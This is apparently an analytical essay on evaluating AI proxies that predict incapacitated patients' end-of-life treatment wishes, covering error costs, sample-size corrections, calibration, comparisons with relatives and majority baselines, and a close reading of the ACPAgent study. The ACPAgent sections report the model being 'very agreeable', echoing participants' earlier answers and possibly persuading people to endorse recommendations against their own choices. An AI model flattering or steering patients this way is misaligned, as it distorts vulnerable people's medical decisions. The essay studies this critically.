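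The argument is strong when the patient might recover or when better evidence might appear. It is weaker for someone whose main fear was years of dependence, because stopping treatment later can't undo the years she has already spent that way. People differ about which mistake they would mind more, so it makes sense to ask them. A researcher who is already asking someone about twenty scenarios can also ask whether, in case of doubt, she would rather doctors treated her or left her alone.

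Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, accept that how bad an error is may vary with the patient's preferences. They also object to the Youden index, which is balanced accuracy on a different scale, because it assumes that being right about each group matters equally, which is almost never true in medicine. In the first stroke scenario, for example, one error about a patient who refused tPA lowers balanced accuracy as much as 39 errors about patients who wanted it. That ratio depends only on the number of people in each group, not on how bad the errors are.

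Once the harm of each error is explicit, the best recommendation may not be the most likely answer. If the patient wants treatment with probability *p*, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × C<sub>T</sub> from treating her and *p* × C<sub>W</sub> from withholding treatment. Treating is better whenever *p* is above C<sub>T</sub> / (C<sub>T</sub> + C<sub>W</sub>). Doctors already reason this way about ovarian tumours. Van Calster and colleagues describe a common rule of operating more extensively when the probability of cancer reaches 10%, which means accepting up to nine needlessly extensive operations for each one on a malignant tumour.

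Suppose the AI system gives the woman in intensive care a 25% chance of wanting CPR, and that wrongly withholding it is five times as bad as wrongly giving it. The system should then recommend CPR, because the chance that she wants it is above the threshold of one in six. Across a hundred such patients, recommending CPR would match the wishes of 25, while recommending refusal would match 75. But if wrongly giving CPR counts as a loss of 1, the average loss would be 0.75 for recommending CPR and 1.25 for recommending refusal. A defender of substituted judgment may object that she would probably have refused, and that the proxy's job is to say so. This objection is hard to answer if a hospital committee decided how bad each error is, but easier if she had said herself that doctors should try when in doubt.

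Averages can also hide the direction of errors. Some researchers rate how strongly patient and surrogate want each treatment and average the differences. Clayton and colleagues summarise one such study in which spouses had a mean difference of 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.94. With so much spread, the mean must be close to zero partly because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, which makes the spouses look more accurate than they were. In another study in their review, less advance planning was associated with undertreatment errors among Black surrogates and overtreatment errors among white ones. A pooled figure would make both groups look more accurate than they were. An AI proxy's errors could cancel out in the same way, so researchers should count each kind of error separately for each group.

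### When 75 decisions are worth 34

A small test of an AI proxy might put five scenarios to each of 15 people, for 75 decisions. These decisions are not independent evidence, because a proxy that misjudges how religious someone is will probably get several of that person's answers wrong.

The survey statistician Leslie Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models, measures how much this matters:

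design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between the scores on one person's answers. With five answers each and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 75 decisions carry as much information as about 34 independent ones (75 / 2.2). If the proxy matches 80% of them, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 71% to 89%, but the corrected one runs from 67% to 93%. The test couldn't show whether the proxy was about as good as the average relative or right nine times in ten.

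The loss can be much larger. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was only 0.258, but with 20 answers per prompt the design effect was 5.9, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error tripled after accounting for questions that shared a passage.

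Even the corrected interval is probably too narrow with 15 people, because the correction needs a fair number of groups to work properly. *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum. With 11 to 20 groups, a significance test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 8% to 12% of the time. The most efficient remedy is to recruit more people and give each one fewer scenarios. Adding 15 people with five scenarios each would double the effective sample to 68, whereas doubling the scenarios for the original 15 would raise it only to about 41.

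Running the proxy again on the same decisions doesn't help much either. Averaging repeated answers is sensible, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. But a team that runs its proxy ten times on 75 decisions still has 75 decisions, and Miller warns against treating the repeated answers as independent.

Comparing two proxies is easier than scoring one, if both answer the same questions. If the son and the AI system both predict the woman's answers, researchers can take the difference between their scores on each scenario, average it for each principal, and then compare across principals. Questions that are hard for the son will tend to be hard for the AI system too, and subtracting removes much of the effect of that shared difficulty. If their scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be if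 they had answered separate questions.

### Easy and hard scenarios

These corrections account only for the small number of people. All 15 answered the same five scenarios, and a different five might have given a quite different score. In a 1997 study covered by Clayton and colleagues' review, relatives' accuracy ranged from 17% to 97% depending on the scenario. In another study it reached 99%, but only for treatment in the patient's current state of health. A third study tested the same pairs of people on two scenarios and found 71% accuracy for severe dementia and 36% for stroke.

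So whoever picks the scenarios has a lot of control over the score. If a test had four questions like the first stroke scenario and one like the last, Bryant's surrogates would score about 87%. With the proportions reversed, they would score 58%.

How a scenario is presented also matters. Clayton and colleagues describe an experiment in which some surrogates saw a video of a patient with advanced dementia while others only heard a description. All who saw the video predicted correctly, compared with a third of the others. With only 14 pairs and three options for care, these figures are weak evidence, but an AI proxy working from a written scenario may well be predicting a choice about something the principal pictured differently.

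*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared language models' judgments on real moral dilemmas with people's. The models were close to human opinion where people mostly agreed, but where people were split they failed to capture the range of views and tended towards the majority's. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found large differences between subjects. Anthropic's Claude matched the majority of human annotators on 89% of cases overall, but on 94% of those about duty and 82% of those about justice. Both papers compare models with groups rather than with one person, but they suggest that an AI proxy would score highest on scenarios where almost any proxy would score well.

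Dropping all the easy scenarios would be a mistake, because hospitals have easy cases too. A realistic mix of hospital decisions is best for estimating how a proxy would perform there, while scenarios that divide people are best for testing whether it matches the individual's own wishes. A study can do both if it reports each scenario separately, along with how the principals' answers were split.

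### Wishes that do not fit a yes or a no

Bryant and colleagues gave no "undecided" option. They admit that this forced people into decisions they were uncomfortable with or did not fully understand, but point out that a real stroke also forces such decisions. That is a better reason for leaving out "undecided" than for allowing only yes or no, because patients can give doctors conditional instructions even when time is short.

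A patient might want a ventilator for two weeks, but want doctors to remove it if she still couldn't recognise anyone by then. Asked whether she would want a ventilator, she ticks yes. A proxy that predicts yes is marked correct, even if it would keep her on the machine for a year. One that predicts no because she wouldn't want to stay on it for long is marked wrong, though it may understand her better.

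Researchers can recover some of this by dividing the decision into stages. They can ask about the first day, then about two weeks with no improvement, and then about two weeks with some improvement, and check whether the proxy changes its answer at the same points as the principal. This uses up questions quickly, and because the answers come from the same person about the same illness, they will be closely correlated, so three may count for little more than one in the sample-size calculation. They are still useful because they test whether the proxy can predict when she would want to stop.

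It also helps to record what people ask before they answer. Bryant's participants had so many questions that the team drew up standard replies after the first week. If a patient asks whether she would be able to speak afterwards, her answer probably depends on it, so the scenario should include that information. The reasons behind a choice matter too, because a proxy that matches a person's choice for the wrong reason in one scenario can fail to match it in the next. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, people and models often gave different moral grounds for the same verdict, with an overlap of only 0.235 on a scale from 0 to 1 in cases about duty.

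### Scoring confidence and the choice not to answer

The preference predictors that Funer and Hempeler describe would produce probabilities, and a yes-or-no score discards most of that information. A proxy that gives a 51% chance that the woman wants CPR gets the same score as one that gives 99%. Doctors would treat these two predictions very differently, so it matters whether the probabilities are accurate.

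A proxy is well calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives an 80% chance of wanting treatment, about 80% do want it. Bryant's surrogates rated their certainty from 0 to 10. Their average ratings across the four scenarios were 8.4, 8.0, 7.8 and 7.5, while agreement fell from 96% to 49%. Bryant and colleagues took this as a sign that people are calibrated to some degree. Certainty did fall along with agreement, but only slightly. The scale did not ask for probabilities, so this isn't a strict test of calibration, but a doctor would have learned very little from how sure a relative sounded.

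Besides being calibrated, a tool has to give higher probabilities to people who want treatment than to those who don't. A tool that gave every patient in the first stroke scenario a 97.5% chance of wanting tPA could be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing between the two groups. The usual measure of this ability is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who wanted treatment has a higher probability than a randomly chosen person who refused. The tool that gives everyone the same probability gets 0.5, which is chance level. Van Calster and colleagues show that AUROC isn't enough by itself either. Dividing all of a model's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged but make its advice useless.

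The Brier score combines the two. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. A proxy that gives a 60% chance of yes scores 0.16 if the answer is yes and 0.36 if it is no. If 60% is the correct probability, its score averages 0.24, whereas exaggerating to 99% would raise the average to 0.39. Van Calster and colleagues call measures of this kind proper, meaning that no proxy can expect to do better than one with the correct probabilities. The Brier score also depends on how lopsided the answers are. Giving everyone the same probability of 97.5% on the first stroke scenario scores 0.024, which looks excellent, so researchers should report the improvement over that constant guess. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* reports this kind of improvement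 for a model that detects heart disease.

A proxy with good probability estimates can also decline to answer when it is unsure, which can change its score a good deal. Among the 2,750 couples in Clayton and colleagues' review, leaving out the uncertain answers raises the surrogates' accuracy from 62–77% to about 74–87%. Neither figure is much use without the share of questions the surrogates answered, since a proxy could reach 100% by answering only the easiest one.

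Declining also has a downside, because somebody else then has to decide. Suppose that, compared with treating someone against her wishes, declining is half as bad and wrongly withholding treatment is still five times as bad. The proxy should then recommend withholding treatment when the probability that she wants it is below 10%, recommend treating when it is above 50%, and decline in between. The earlier calculation favoured treating the woman with a 25% chance of wanting CPR, but the proxy would now leave the decision to her son.

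Whether this is an improvement depends on how well the son does with the decisions he receives. Suppose the AI system would match 80 of 100 decisions if it answered them all, but it declines the 40 it is least sure about and matches 57 of the other 60. If the son matches 68% of the 40, the average for relatives, the combined total is 84. But the decisions that are hard for the system may also be hard for him, and if he matches only half of them, the total falls to 77, which is worse than the system alone. A test of a proxy that can decline should therefore include the relative or doctor who takes over, and score their answers on the declined decisions.

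## Does it matter whether the person has already seen the AI's answer?

In the scenario test, the principal answers before seeing the proxy's prediction. Researchers can also show her the prediction and ask whether it fits her wishes. A small study in Singapore shows that the two methods can give quite different scores for the same decisions.

### The ACPAgent study

For *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Kellie Sim and colleagues built an AI proxy called ACPAgent on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Their 15 participants were aged 41 to 68, and most had a close relative or friend with a life-limiting illness. Six could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them.

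Each participant first filled in a profile. They picked the daily activities and goals of care that mattered most to them, such as independence or avoiding suffering, and rated from 1 to 10 how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. They then went through five scenarios about having cancer, which began with a treatable infection and ended with a possible stroke and only weeks to live. Each scenario included a question about CPR and had three steps.

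1. The participant chose for or against CPR and gave a reason.
2. ACPAgent showed its own recommendation, with an explanation that drew on the participant's profile.
3. The participant said whether the recommendation fitted what they would want, and could tell ACPAgent what it had missed.

Nobody retrained the model, though the participants thought of the process as training. The software put the profile and the participant's responses from the latest round into the next prompt. It left out anything from earlier rounds, even though the prompt told the model that it had long-term memory and should learn as it went along.

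### 65 endorsements, 56 matches

Participants endorsed ACPAgent's recommendation in 65 of 75 decisions (86.7%, the study's headline figure). In nine of those 65, ACPAgent had recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen. Sim and colleagues say they had not expected this.

The ACPAgent paper does not report how often the recommendations matched participants' prior choices, but it lists both answers for every decision, so we can count the matches. The participant and ACPAgent both chose CPR in 26 cases and both refused it in 30, which gives 56 matches out of 75 (74.7%) and a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of about 0.50. ACPAgent recommended CPR to someone who had refused it in 13 cases, and recommended against it for someone who wanted it in six.

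Giving everyone the most common answer to each scenario would have matched 53 of the 75 choices, or 70.7%. This slightly overstates the rule's accuracy, because each person's own answer helped determine which answer was most common. If that answer were excluded, the rule would match about 49. ACPAgent matched three to seven more choices than the rule, depending on the count, but with only 15 people that difference could easily be luck.

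For some participants the two measures differed widely. ACPAgent matched one 51-year-old man's choices in only two of five scenarios, but he endorsed its recommendations in four. He still thought decisions about life support were too painful to leave to a bot. It also matched two of another man's choices, and he endorsed all five recommendations. He had never heard of advance care planning. These two men account for five of the nine reversals.

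Counting endorsements also makes it harder to tell a good proxy from a bad one. Participants endorsed every recommendation that matched their choice, and nine of the 19 that didn't, or 47%. If people treated other proxies the same way, a proxy with agreement rate *m* would have:

endorsement rate = *m* + (1 − *m*) × 0.47

A proxy that tossed a coin would match half the choices, and people would endorse 74% of its recommendations. The rule based on the most common answer would get about 85% endorsement, almost the same as ACPAgent. These figures are rough because people would probably be less forgiving if a coin toss had led the proxy to recommend against CPR during a treatable infection. But they show how a proxy that knows nothing about the individual could get an endorsement rate in the eighties.

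### Was ACPAgent repeating people's last answer?

The individual decisions also give a good idea of where ACPAgent's recommendations came from. The table compares ACPAgent with two simple rules, one that gives everybody the most common answer and one that repeats the participant's choice from the previous scenario.

| Scenario | Participants who chose CPR | Matches: ACPAgent | Matches: most common answer | Matches: participant's previous answer |
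|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatable infection | 12 of 15 | 12 | 12 | none available |
| Incurable cancer, 1–2 years to live | 8 of 15 | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Bedbound after chemotherapy | 3 of 15 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Nursing home, money tight | 6 of 15 | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| Weeks to live, semi-conscious | 3 of 15 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

ACPAgent beat the most common answer in the two scenarios that divided people most, apparently by using information about each participant, mainly their previous choice. From the second scenario on, its recommendation was the same as the participant's previous choice in 57 of 60 cases. It matched 44 of those 60 decisions, and repeating the previous choice would have matched 43.

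A proxy for someone with steady views should keep giving the same answer, so the best test is whether it anticipates when people change their minds. Participants switched their answer from one scenario to the next 17 times, and ACPAgent anticipated only two of the switches. The two men who switched most often both chose yes, yes, no, yes, no. ACPAgent recommended yes, yes, yes, no, yes to each of them, so from the second scenario on, every recommendation matched the man's previous answer.

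The design of the prompt may have made this worse. It included the participant's last choice and whether they had agreed with ACPAgent's last recommendation, but not the recommendation itself. Suppose someone refused CPR and then agreed with ACPAgent's recommendation to have it. The next prompt would record a refusal followed by an agreement, which looks as if the person had confirmed the refusal. Nothing in the prompt would show the change of mind unless the participant had explained it in a comment.

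The participants noticed some of this. One complained that ACPAgent was "just very agreeable" and wanted it to be more critical. He had chosen CPR in all five scenarios, and ACPAgent had recommended it in all five, including the one in which he was semi-conscious with weeks to live. Others said it had overlooked their finances or their family's feelings. A widow wanted CPR in most scenarios even though she knew it rarely works, because her children would feel less guilty if somebody had tried. That would be hard to guess from a profile about pain, cost and general goals.

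The figure of 56 matches may also reflect the influence of earlier recommendations. By the fourth scenario, participants had already read three recommendations, each with reasons based on their own values. Nine of the 15 revised their profiles between rounds, so what they had read may have influenced both the answers ACPAgent had to predict and the information it used to predict them. Only the first scenario was free of this influence, and there ACPAgent matched 12 of 15 choices, the same number it would have matched by recommending CPR to everyone.

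Researchers can avoid the problem by collecting the person's answers to all the scenarios before showing any recommendation. If they want to study training as well, they can set aside a few scenarios that the person answers at the start and the proxy never discusses.

### Did the nine reversals show persuasion or clearer wishes?

Sim and colleagues suggest that ACPAgent's reasoning worked as a "reflective mirror". On this view, someone who had ticked "no CPR" without much thought read an explanation that connected the scenario with what they cared about, and realised the explanation was right. One woman said the bot had given her "words that describe what I'm feeling", which became the paper's title. Another felt the bot was training her rather than the other way round. People often come to such questions without a settled view, so a good explanation could plausibly help them find one.

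However, the woman whose remark gave the paper its title wasn't one of the people who changed their minds. She refused CPR in all five scenarios, and ACPAgent agreed with her each time. Her remark therefore shows that ACPAgent could put her view into words, but not that it could correct her view.

Alternatively, ACPAgent may have talked people into its answer, or they may have gone along with it to be agreeable. They read a fluent case for only one side, and the interface did not let them question the reasoning. They also believed they had trained the system themselves. Sim and colleagues acknowledge that presenting it as personalised may have made people trust it more, and they list anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, among the biases that may have affected the results.

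I think persuasion or acquiescence is the more likely explanation for most of the nine. After the first scenario, ACPAgent contradicted a participant 16 times, and 15 of those times it recommended what they had chosen in the previous scenario. I would be surprised if an answer carried over from different circumstances were so often what the person really wanted. It is possible, though, because some people may have decided on reflection that the circumstances shouldn't have changed their answer.

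### Choice blindness

People can give sincere-sounding reasons for a choice they never made. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2005. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the experiment. Participants looked at pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but in three of 15 trials used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants failed to point out 87% of the swaps at the time, and some explained their choice by features that only the rejected face had.

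Choosing between faces is a matter of taste and has few consequences. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same thing with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements, such as one that large-scale government monitoring of email to fight crime and terrorism should be forbidden. While the participants filled in the second page, a slip of paper came off the first page and exposed reversed versions of some statements, so that "forbidden" became "permitted". The experimenters then asked them to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which now meant the opposite of what they had intended.

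Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own. Three raters who didn't know the participants' original views judged that 53% had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at catching the reversals. Participants noticed reversals of more extreme answers more often, but even at the very ends of the scale they missed almost a third.

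The ACPAgent study differs importantly in that its participants had just recorded their own choice and knew that the recommendation was the AI's, not their own. Still, if someone endorses a recommendation and gives a thoughtful reason for it, the reason doesn't show that they held that view before they read it.

Researchers disagree about how often people in these experiments really fail to notice a swap. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer, and showed each of them the wrong one eight times. Participants reported 56% of the swaps. After learning about the swaps, they could identify 83% of the ones they hadn't reported, and they rarely picked a trial without a swap. Their pupils had also widened at the wrong photographs, whether or not they said anything. In a repeat of the experiment with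 black-and-white faces, though, participants could later identify only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported, so some of those may really have gone unnoticed.

This is encouraging about people's self-knowledge, but it doesn't make endorsements more reliable. Ten people in the first experiment never reported a swap. All ten said afterwards that they had noticed, nine had assumed it was part of the experiment, and eight had given reasons for the wrong picture anyway. If people will defend a photograph they know they didn't choose, a workshop participant may well tick "Yes, this aligns with what I would want" without meaning much by it.

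*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) makes a similar point about the people whose judgments developers use to train AI models. It describes an experiment in which 50 people chose the better response from pairs of AI responses, with 200 secret swaps in all. Developers receive the same wrong label whether someone misses a swap or notices it and keeps quiet.

The experiment also suggests a way to check an endorsement. Some participants did not report a swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice. In a test of an AI proxy, raters who don't know what the person chose or endorsed could read the person's reasons and judge which answer those reasons support. If a woman endorses CPR but all her reasons are about not wanting to suffer, researchers shouldn't rely much on her endorsement.

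### Two ways to find out

Researchers could check whether participants had only gone along with ACPAgent by giving them the same scenarios a few weeks later, without any recommendations. Those who had would probably return to their first answers. Sim and colleagues couldn't test this because each participant attended a single workshop. A second group should reconsider its answers without seeing an AI recommendation, since some people will change their minds anyway.

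But a lasting new answer doesn't prove that the person saw their old wish more clearly, because they could have been talked into the answer quickly and still hold it for years. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* cites several studies in which people came to like an option more after choosing it and the rejected one less. Hall and colleagues suspected that some of their participants would have kept the reversed opinions if nobody had told them about the trick.

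The second check deals with this by randomizing which recommendation participants see. ACPAgent would first make its real recommendation in private. A coin toss would then decide whether the participant saw a case for or against CPR, and the model would write equally good reasons for either. Among participants who saw a case against their own choice, the researchers would compare those whose choice ACPAgent had really disagreed with and those whose choice it had agreed with. If both groups changed their minds equally often, people were accepting whatever they were shown. If the first group did so much more often, ACPAgent's disagreements would seem to reflect something about their wishes that their first answers had missed.

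This involves deceiving people about a sensitive subject, so the researchers would have to explain the deception afterwards and keep the random answers out of anyone's care plan. A milder version would show people the arguments for each side together and ask which fits better. It couldn't measure how persuasive a single recommendation is, but it would be a fairer way to help people decide.

An endorsement can be useful even if it is no evidence that the proxy predicted well. Suppose a woman refuses CPR, decides she wants it after reading ACPAgent's reasons for having it, and still wants it a month later. Her doctors should follow her new choice, whatever caused it, because she is entitled to change her mind. But ACPAgent predicted her earlier choice wrongly, and that kind of mistake matters when she is unconscious, because she can't read its reasons and accept or reject them.

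## Do AI proxies predict better than relatives, or than a guess from what most people want?

To judge an AI proxy that matches 75% of a woman's choices, we need to know how well her relatives would have done on the same scenarios and how many other people gave the same answers she did. Several predictors have beaten relatives, but it is much less clear that they did so by using information about the individual.

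### How well relatives predict

The usual figure for relatives' accuracy, 68%, comes from a review of 16 studies that Shalowitz and colleagues published in 2006. In the same research, two popular remedies did not improve accuracy. Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than the next of kin the law would have appointed, and surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate than those who hadn't. In several studies, doctors did worse than relatives.

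The evidence on whether discussion helps surrogates predict a patient's wishes looks more mixed in Clayton and colleagues' review of dementia research. In a 1998 study of 300 pairs, surrogates had nearly twice the odds of predicting correctly if the patient had talked to them in detail about end-of-life care. In the study of 2,750 couples, surrogates who had talked with their partners were less uncertain, but no kind of planning was associated with fewer wrong answers.

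Across the studies in that review, accuracy ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. Both extremes come from the video experiment, which had only 14 pairs, so the middle half of the results, from 64% to 75%, is a better guide. Some of the spread depends on who the surrogate is. In a study of 249 couples, wives were right 74% of the time and husbands 69%. The gap was wider in the Alzheimer's scenario, at 70% for wives and 59% for husbands. An AI proxy therefore needs higher accuracy to outperform wives than to outperform husbands.

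### Relatives who answer for themselves

Substituted judgment requires surrogates to set their own preferences aside, which is hard. Projection is psychologists' term for the habit of treating one's own preferences as a guide to someone else's.

Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, measured its effect in an online survey of US adults. Respondents read about an 85-year-old who was unconscious after a sudden illness such as a heart attack, then said whether the patient's spouse should choose comfort care or treatment that might extend life. The researchers randomly varied whether the patient had dementia and what, if anything, an advance directive requested. They also asked respondents what they would want for themselves.

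When the patient had left no wishes on record, respondents' recommendations varied widely with what they wanted for themselves. *Decision-Making by Medical Surrogates for End-of-Life Patients*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that for a patient with dementia, 11% of respondents who preferred comfort care for themselves recommended extending life, compared with 51% of those who would want their own lives extended despite disability. For a patient without dementia, the figures were 49% and 92%.

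Nicholas and other researchers published a larger study in *JAMA Network Open* in October 2026, with nearly 6,000 participants. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that people who would want life-sustaining treatment for themselves were again more likely to recommend it for the patient. Respondents were also 18.6 percentage points less likely to recommend life-sustaining treatment if the patient had dementia, even when an advance directive asked for it.

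The patient in these surveys was imaginary. A daughter knows more about her parent, so she may project less, but there are signs that real families project too. Clayton and colleagues cover a study of 235 pairs in which differences in how people rated quality of life predicted the surrogates' errors in all three illnesses tested.

Projecting is a reasonable guess if families think alike, and it is possible to work out how alike they would have to be. Let *p* be the share of patients who would refuse a treatment, and suppose the same share of their children would refuse it for themselves. If *r* is the correlation between parents' and children's answers, a child who simply answers for himself will be right this often:

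agreement rate from projection = 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)

If 75% of patients would refuse and the child's and parent's answers are unrelated, projection is right 62.5% of the time. Predicting refusal for every patient would be right 75% of the time, and the child does better than that only if *r* is above one third. If 90% would refuse, *r* has to be above 0.44. So a son who has known his mother all his life can easily predict her wishes less accurately than a stranger who has read an opinion poll.

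### A rule with no information about the patient

Shalowitz and colleagues tested a crude rule based only on the patient's chance of mental recovery. It predicted patients' wishes correctly in 78.5% of cases, about the same as surrogates facing the same scenarios (78.4%).

Many scenarios gave no odds and said only that recovery was, for instance, "unlikely", so Shalowitz and colleagues had the rule predict refusal when a scenario described the outlook negatively and acceptance when it described it positively. They had to leave out scenarios that did not describe the likely outcome, or described one that surveys had not covered. They suspected that the remaining scenarios were easier than average, because many involved the patient's current health or familiar things like comas and CPR. That would explain why surrogates scored ten points above their usual 68%.

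A rule that gives everyone the same answer to a scenario can't match more patients than the most common answer does. The majority baseline, the agreement rate from always giving the most common answer, was therefore at least 78.5% on those scenarios. The surrogates did not exceed it, even though they knew the patients.

Two American studies of older outpatients directly compared surrogates' predictions with predictions based on what most patients wanted. *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices* (Smucker, Houts and colleagues, 2000) asked 401 people aged 65 or over about four treatments in each of nine illnesses. The patients' chosen surrogates predicted no more accurately than a model based on the most common preferences. Having an advance directive or having discussed treatment made no difference.

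In *Predicting Elderly Outpatients' Life-Sustaining Treatment Preferences over Time*, Houts, Smucker and colleagues (2002) asked healthy patients and their surrogates about the same four treatments and nine illnesses three times over two years. This time the majority model predicted patients' choices more accurately than the surrogates did. It was still more accurate when the researchers used the first round of answers to predict choices two years later, even though the surrogates made new predictions. Over the two years, four of the model's 27 items dropped out and five new ones qualified, and every change in the majority's view was towards refusing treatment, so a hospital that relied on such a model would have to update it.

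The model covered 27 of the 36 possible combinations of four treatments and nine illnesses. A combination had to reach a threshold to be included, presumably a clear enough majority. If so, the model made predictions only where most people agreed, which is where a majority rule works best and a relative's knowledge of the patient is least useful. The study is good evidence that majority preferences predict well on questions with a clear majority, but weaker evidence about questions that divide people.

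*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* cites these three studies as a sign that a predictor based on other people's answers might well be more accurate than most relatives. That reading is slightly generous, because the rules only tied with relatives in two of the studies. But the rules were very simple, and one based on better data might do better. When Houts and colleagues added details such as age and gender, the model's lead over surrogates stayed about the same.

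Given these results, an AI proxy can predict a patient's wishes better than the average relative without using anything its developers gave it about that patient. Language models are trained on a great deal of what people write about comas and ventilators, so a model can do this by predicting what most people say they want.

If the majority's answer is the best guess available, doctors should have it, but a hospital could print the majority's answers on a card without needing to train software on anyone's emails. The card would be wrong about people whose wishes differ from the majority's, such as those who would want treatment even in a hopeless coma. Personal data are worth collecting only if they help a proxy recognise these people.

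### AI tests with real people

The largest AI test on real people used Swiss survey data. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* trained three models to predict whether each of 1,811 people would want CPR if their heart or breathing stopped. The first model used demographic facts, the second used information likely to be in a health record, and the third added richer information about the person's preferences. The study used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the people into five groups and tests on each group after training on the other four. The highest accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models predicted more accurately than the participants' own partners.

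The best model also did better than a rule that predicts the majority's preference for everyone. *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life* reports that 58.6% of 1,430 respondents to the same Swiss survey preferred to have CPR, so predicting CPR for everyone would have been right about 59% of the time. The best model was right for 12 more people in every hundred, which avoided nearly three in ten of the rule's mistakes. The comparison is approximate because the two samples are not identical. This improvement is the best evidence so far that software can predict such wishes from facts about the person.

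In the same survey, 92.2% of people would forgo life-prolonging treatment if they ran a high risk of permanent mental incapacity. A model that scored 90% on that question would do worse than always guessing that people would forgo treatment. The 70.6% score on CPR is much more impressive.

The CPR result is less certain to apply to somebody like the woman in intensive care. The models probably predicted answers to a question reported in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, another paper on the Swiss survey. Respondents had to imagine a cardiac or respiratory arrest and say whether they would want to be resuscitated. The question did not mention a stroke, a coma or the chance of recovery. About 94% of the 1,430 respondents had no limitations in daily activities, and most presumably answered with their current health in mind. People who overestimated how often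 CPR works were also more likely to want it, so a model could gain accuracy partly by identifying who is misinformed.

In August 2026, Thiha and colleagues came closer to testing a proxy for particular people. They tested a P4 trained on dilemmas with 12 people, each paired with a relative. The P4 matched 81.7% of the people's choices, compared with 55.0% for relatives alone and 61.7% for relatives who had the AI's help.

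The P4's lead of nearly 27 points is large, but the intervals around these figures are wide. With 12 people, each one accounts for about eight percentage points of the score, so a few unusual families could have changed the result considerably. The relatives also scored lower than in earlier studies. The questions may have been hard, in which case the majority's answer might have done badly too, and the P4's lead would mean more. Or these relatives may have guessed poorly on questions that most people answer alike. Scoring the majority's answer on the same choices would show which explanation is right.

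If the relatives had accepted every recommendation from the AI, they would have scored 81.7%. In practice, its help closed only a quarter of the gap between their unaided score and that figure. If the P4 works alongside relatives, as its proposers intend, their combined score may be the one that matters for patients. Relatives might ignore the software because they distrust it, or because they are confident in a wrong answer. A larger study could record what each relative believed before and after seeing the recommendation.

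### Tests with simulated patients

Recruiting real people for such tests is slow and expensive, and some researchers have used simulated ones. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients created from the answers of real patients with a history of cancer. The answers came from a discrete choice experiment, in which the real patients chose repeatedly between two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost to the patient.

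Each synthetic patient answered 48 questions. GPT-4 saw 28 of the answers and predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 72.7%). When the researchers picked the 28 questions at random, its accuracy was 69.9%. In a separate experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off. It did better when the two treatments differed more obviously.

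Cheng and colleagues compare the 70% with the accuracy of human surrogates. The numbers are close, but the relatives in earlier studies answered different questions about different patients. A surrogate who had studied 28 of a patient's answers might also do better than one relying on memory.

*Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* describes earlier work with about 70% accuracy, which appears to include Cheng and colleagues' own earlier study, as using homogeneous data, meaning that the patients' preferences varied little. If all the patients care about the same things to the same degree, there are no individual differences to find, and GPT-4 can do well by learning what the group wants.

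The later study included such differences. In it, 605 synthetic kidney patients each made six choices between two donor kidneys. The kidneys differed in how long they would work normally, how long they would work poorly, and how long the patient would wait for the transplant. GPT-4 predicted one of a patient's choices correctly 75.5% of the time after seeing one of the others, 78.2% after seeing three and 80.0% after seeing five. Its average confidence, between 76 and 79 out of 100, was close to its accuracy.

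The four extra answers raised GPT-4's accuracy by 4.5 points, a modest gain that suggests it was using something about the individual. But GPT-4 achieved most of its accuracy with just one answer, and much of that accuracy may have come from preferences that nearly all patients share, such as wanting a kidney that works for longer. Testing it with no earlier answers would show how much.

These patients came from a statistical model called a mixed logit. The model gives each patient a set of weights for the features of a kidney and adds them up to get a value, *V*, for each option. The patient then chooses kidney A with this probability:

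probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(V<sub>A</sub> − V<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

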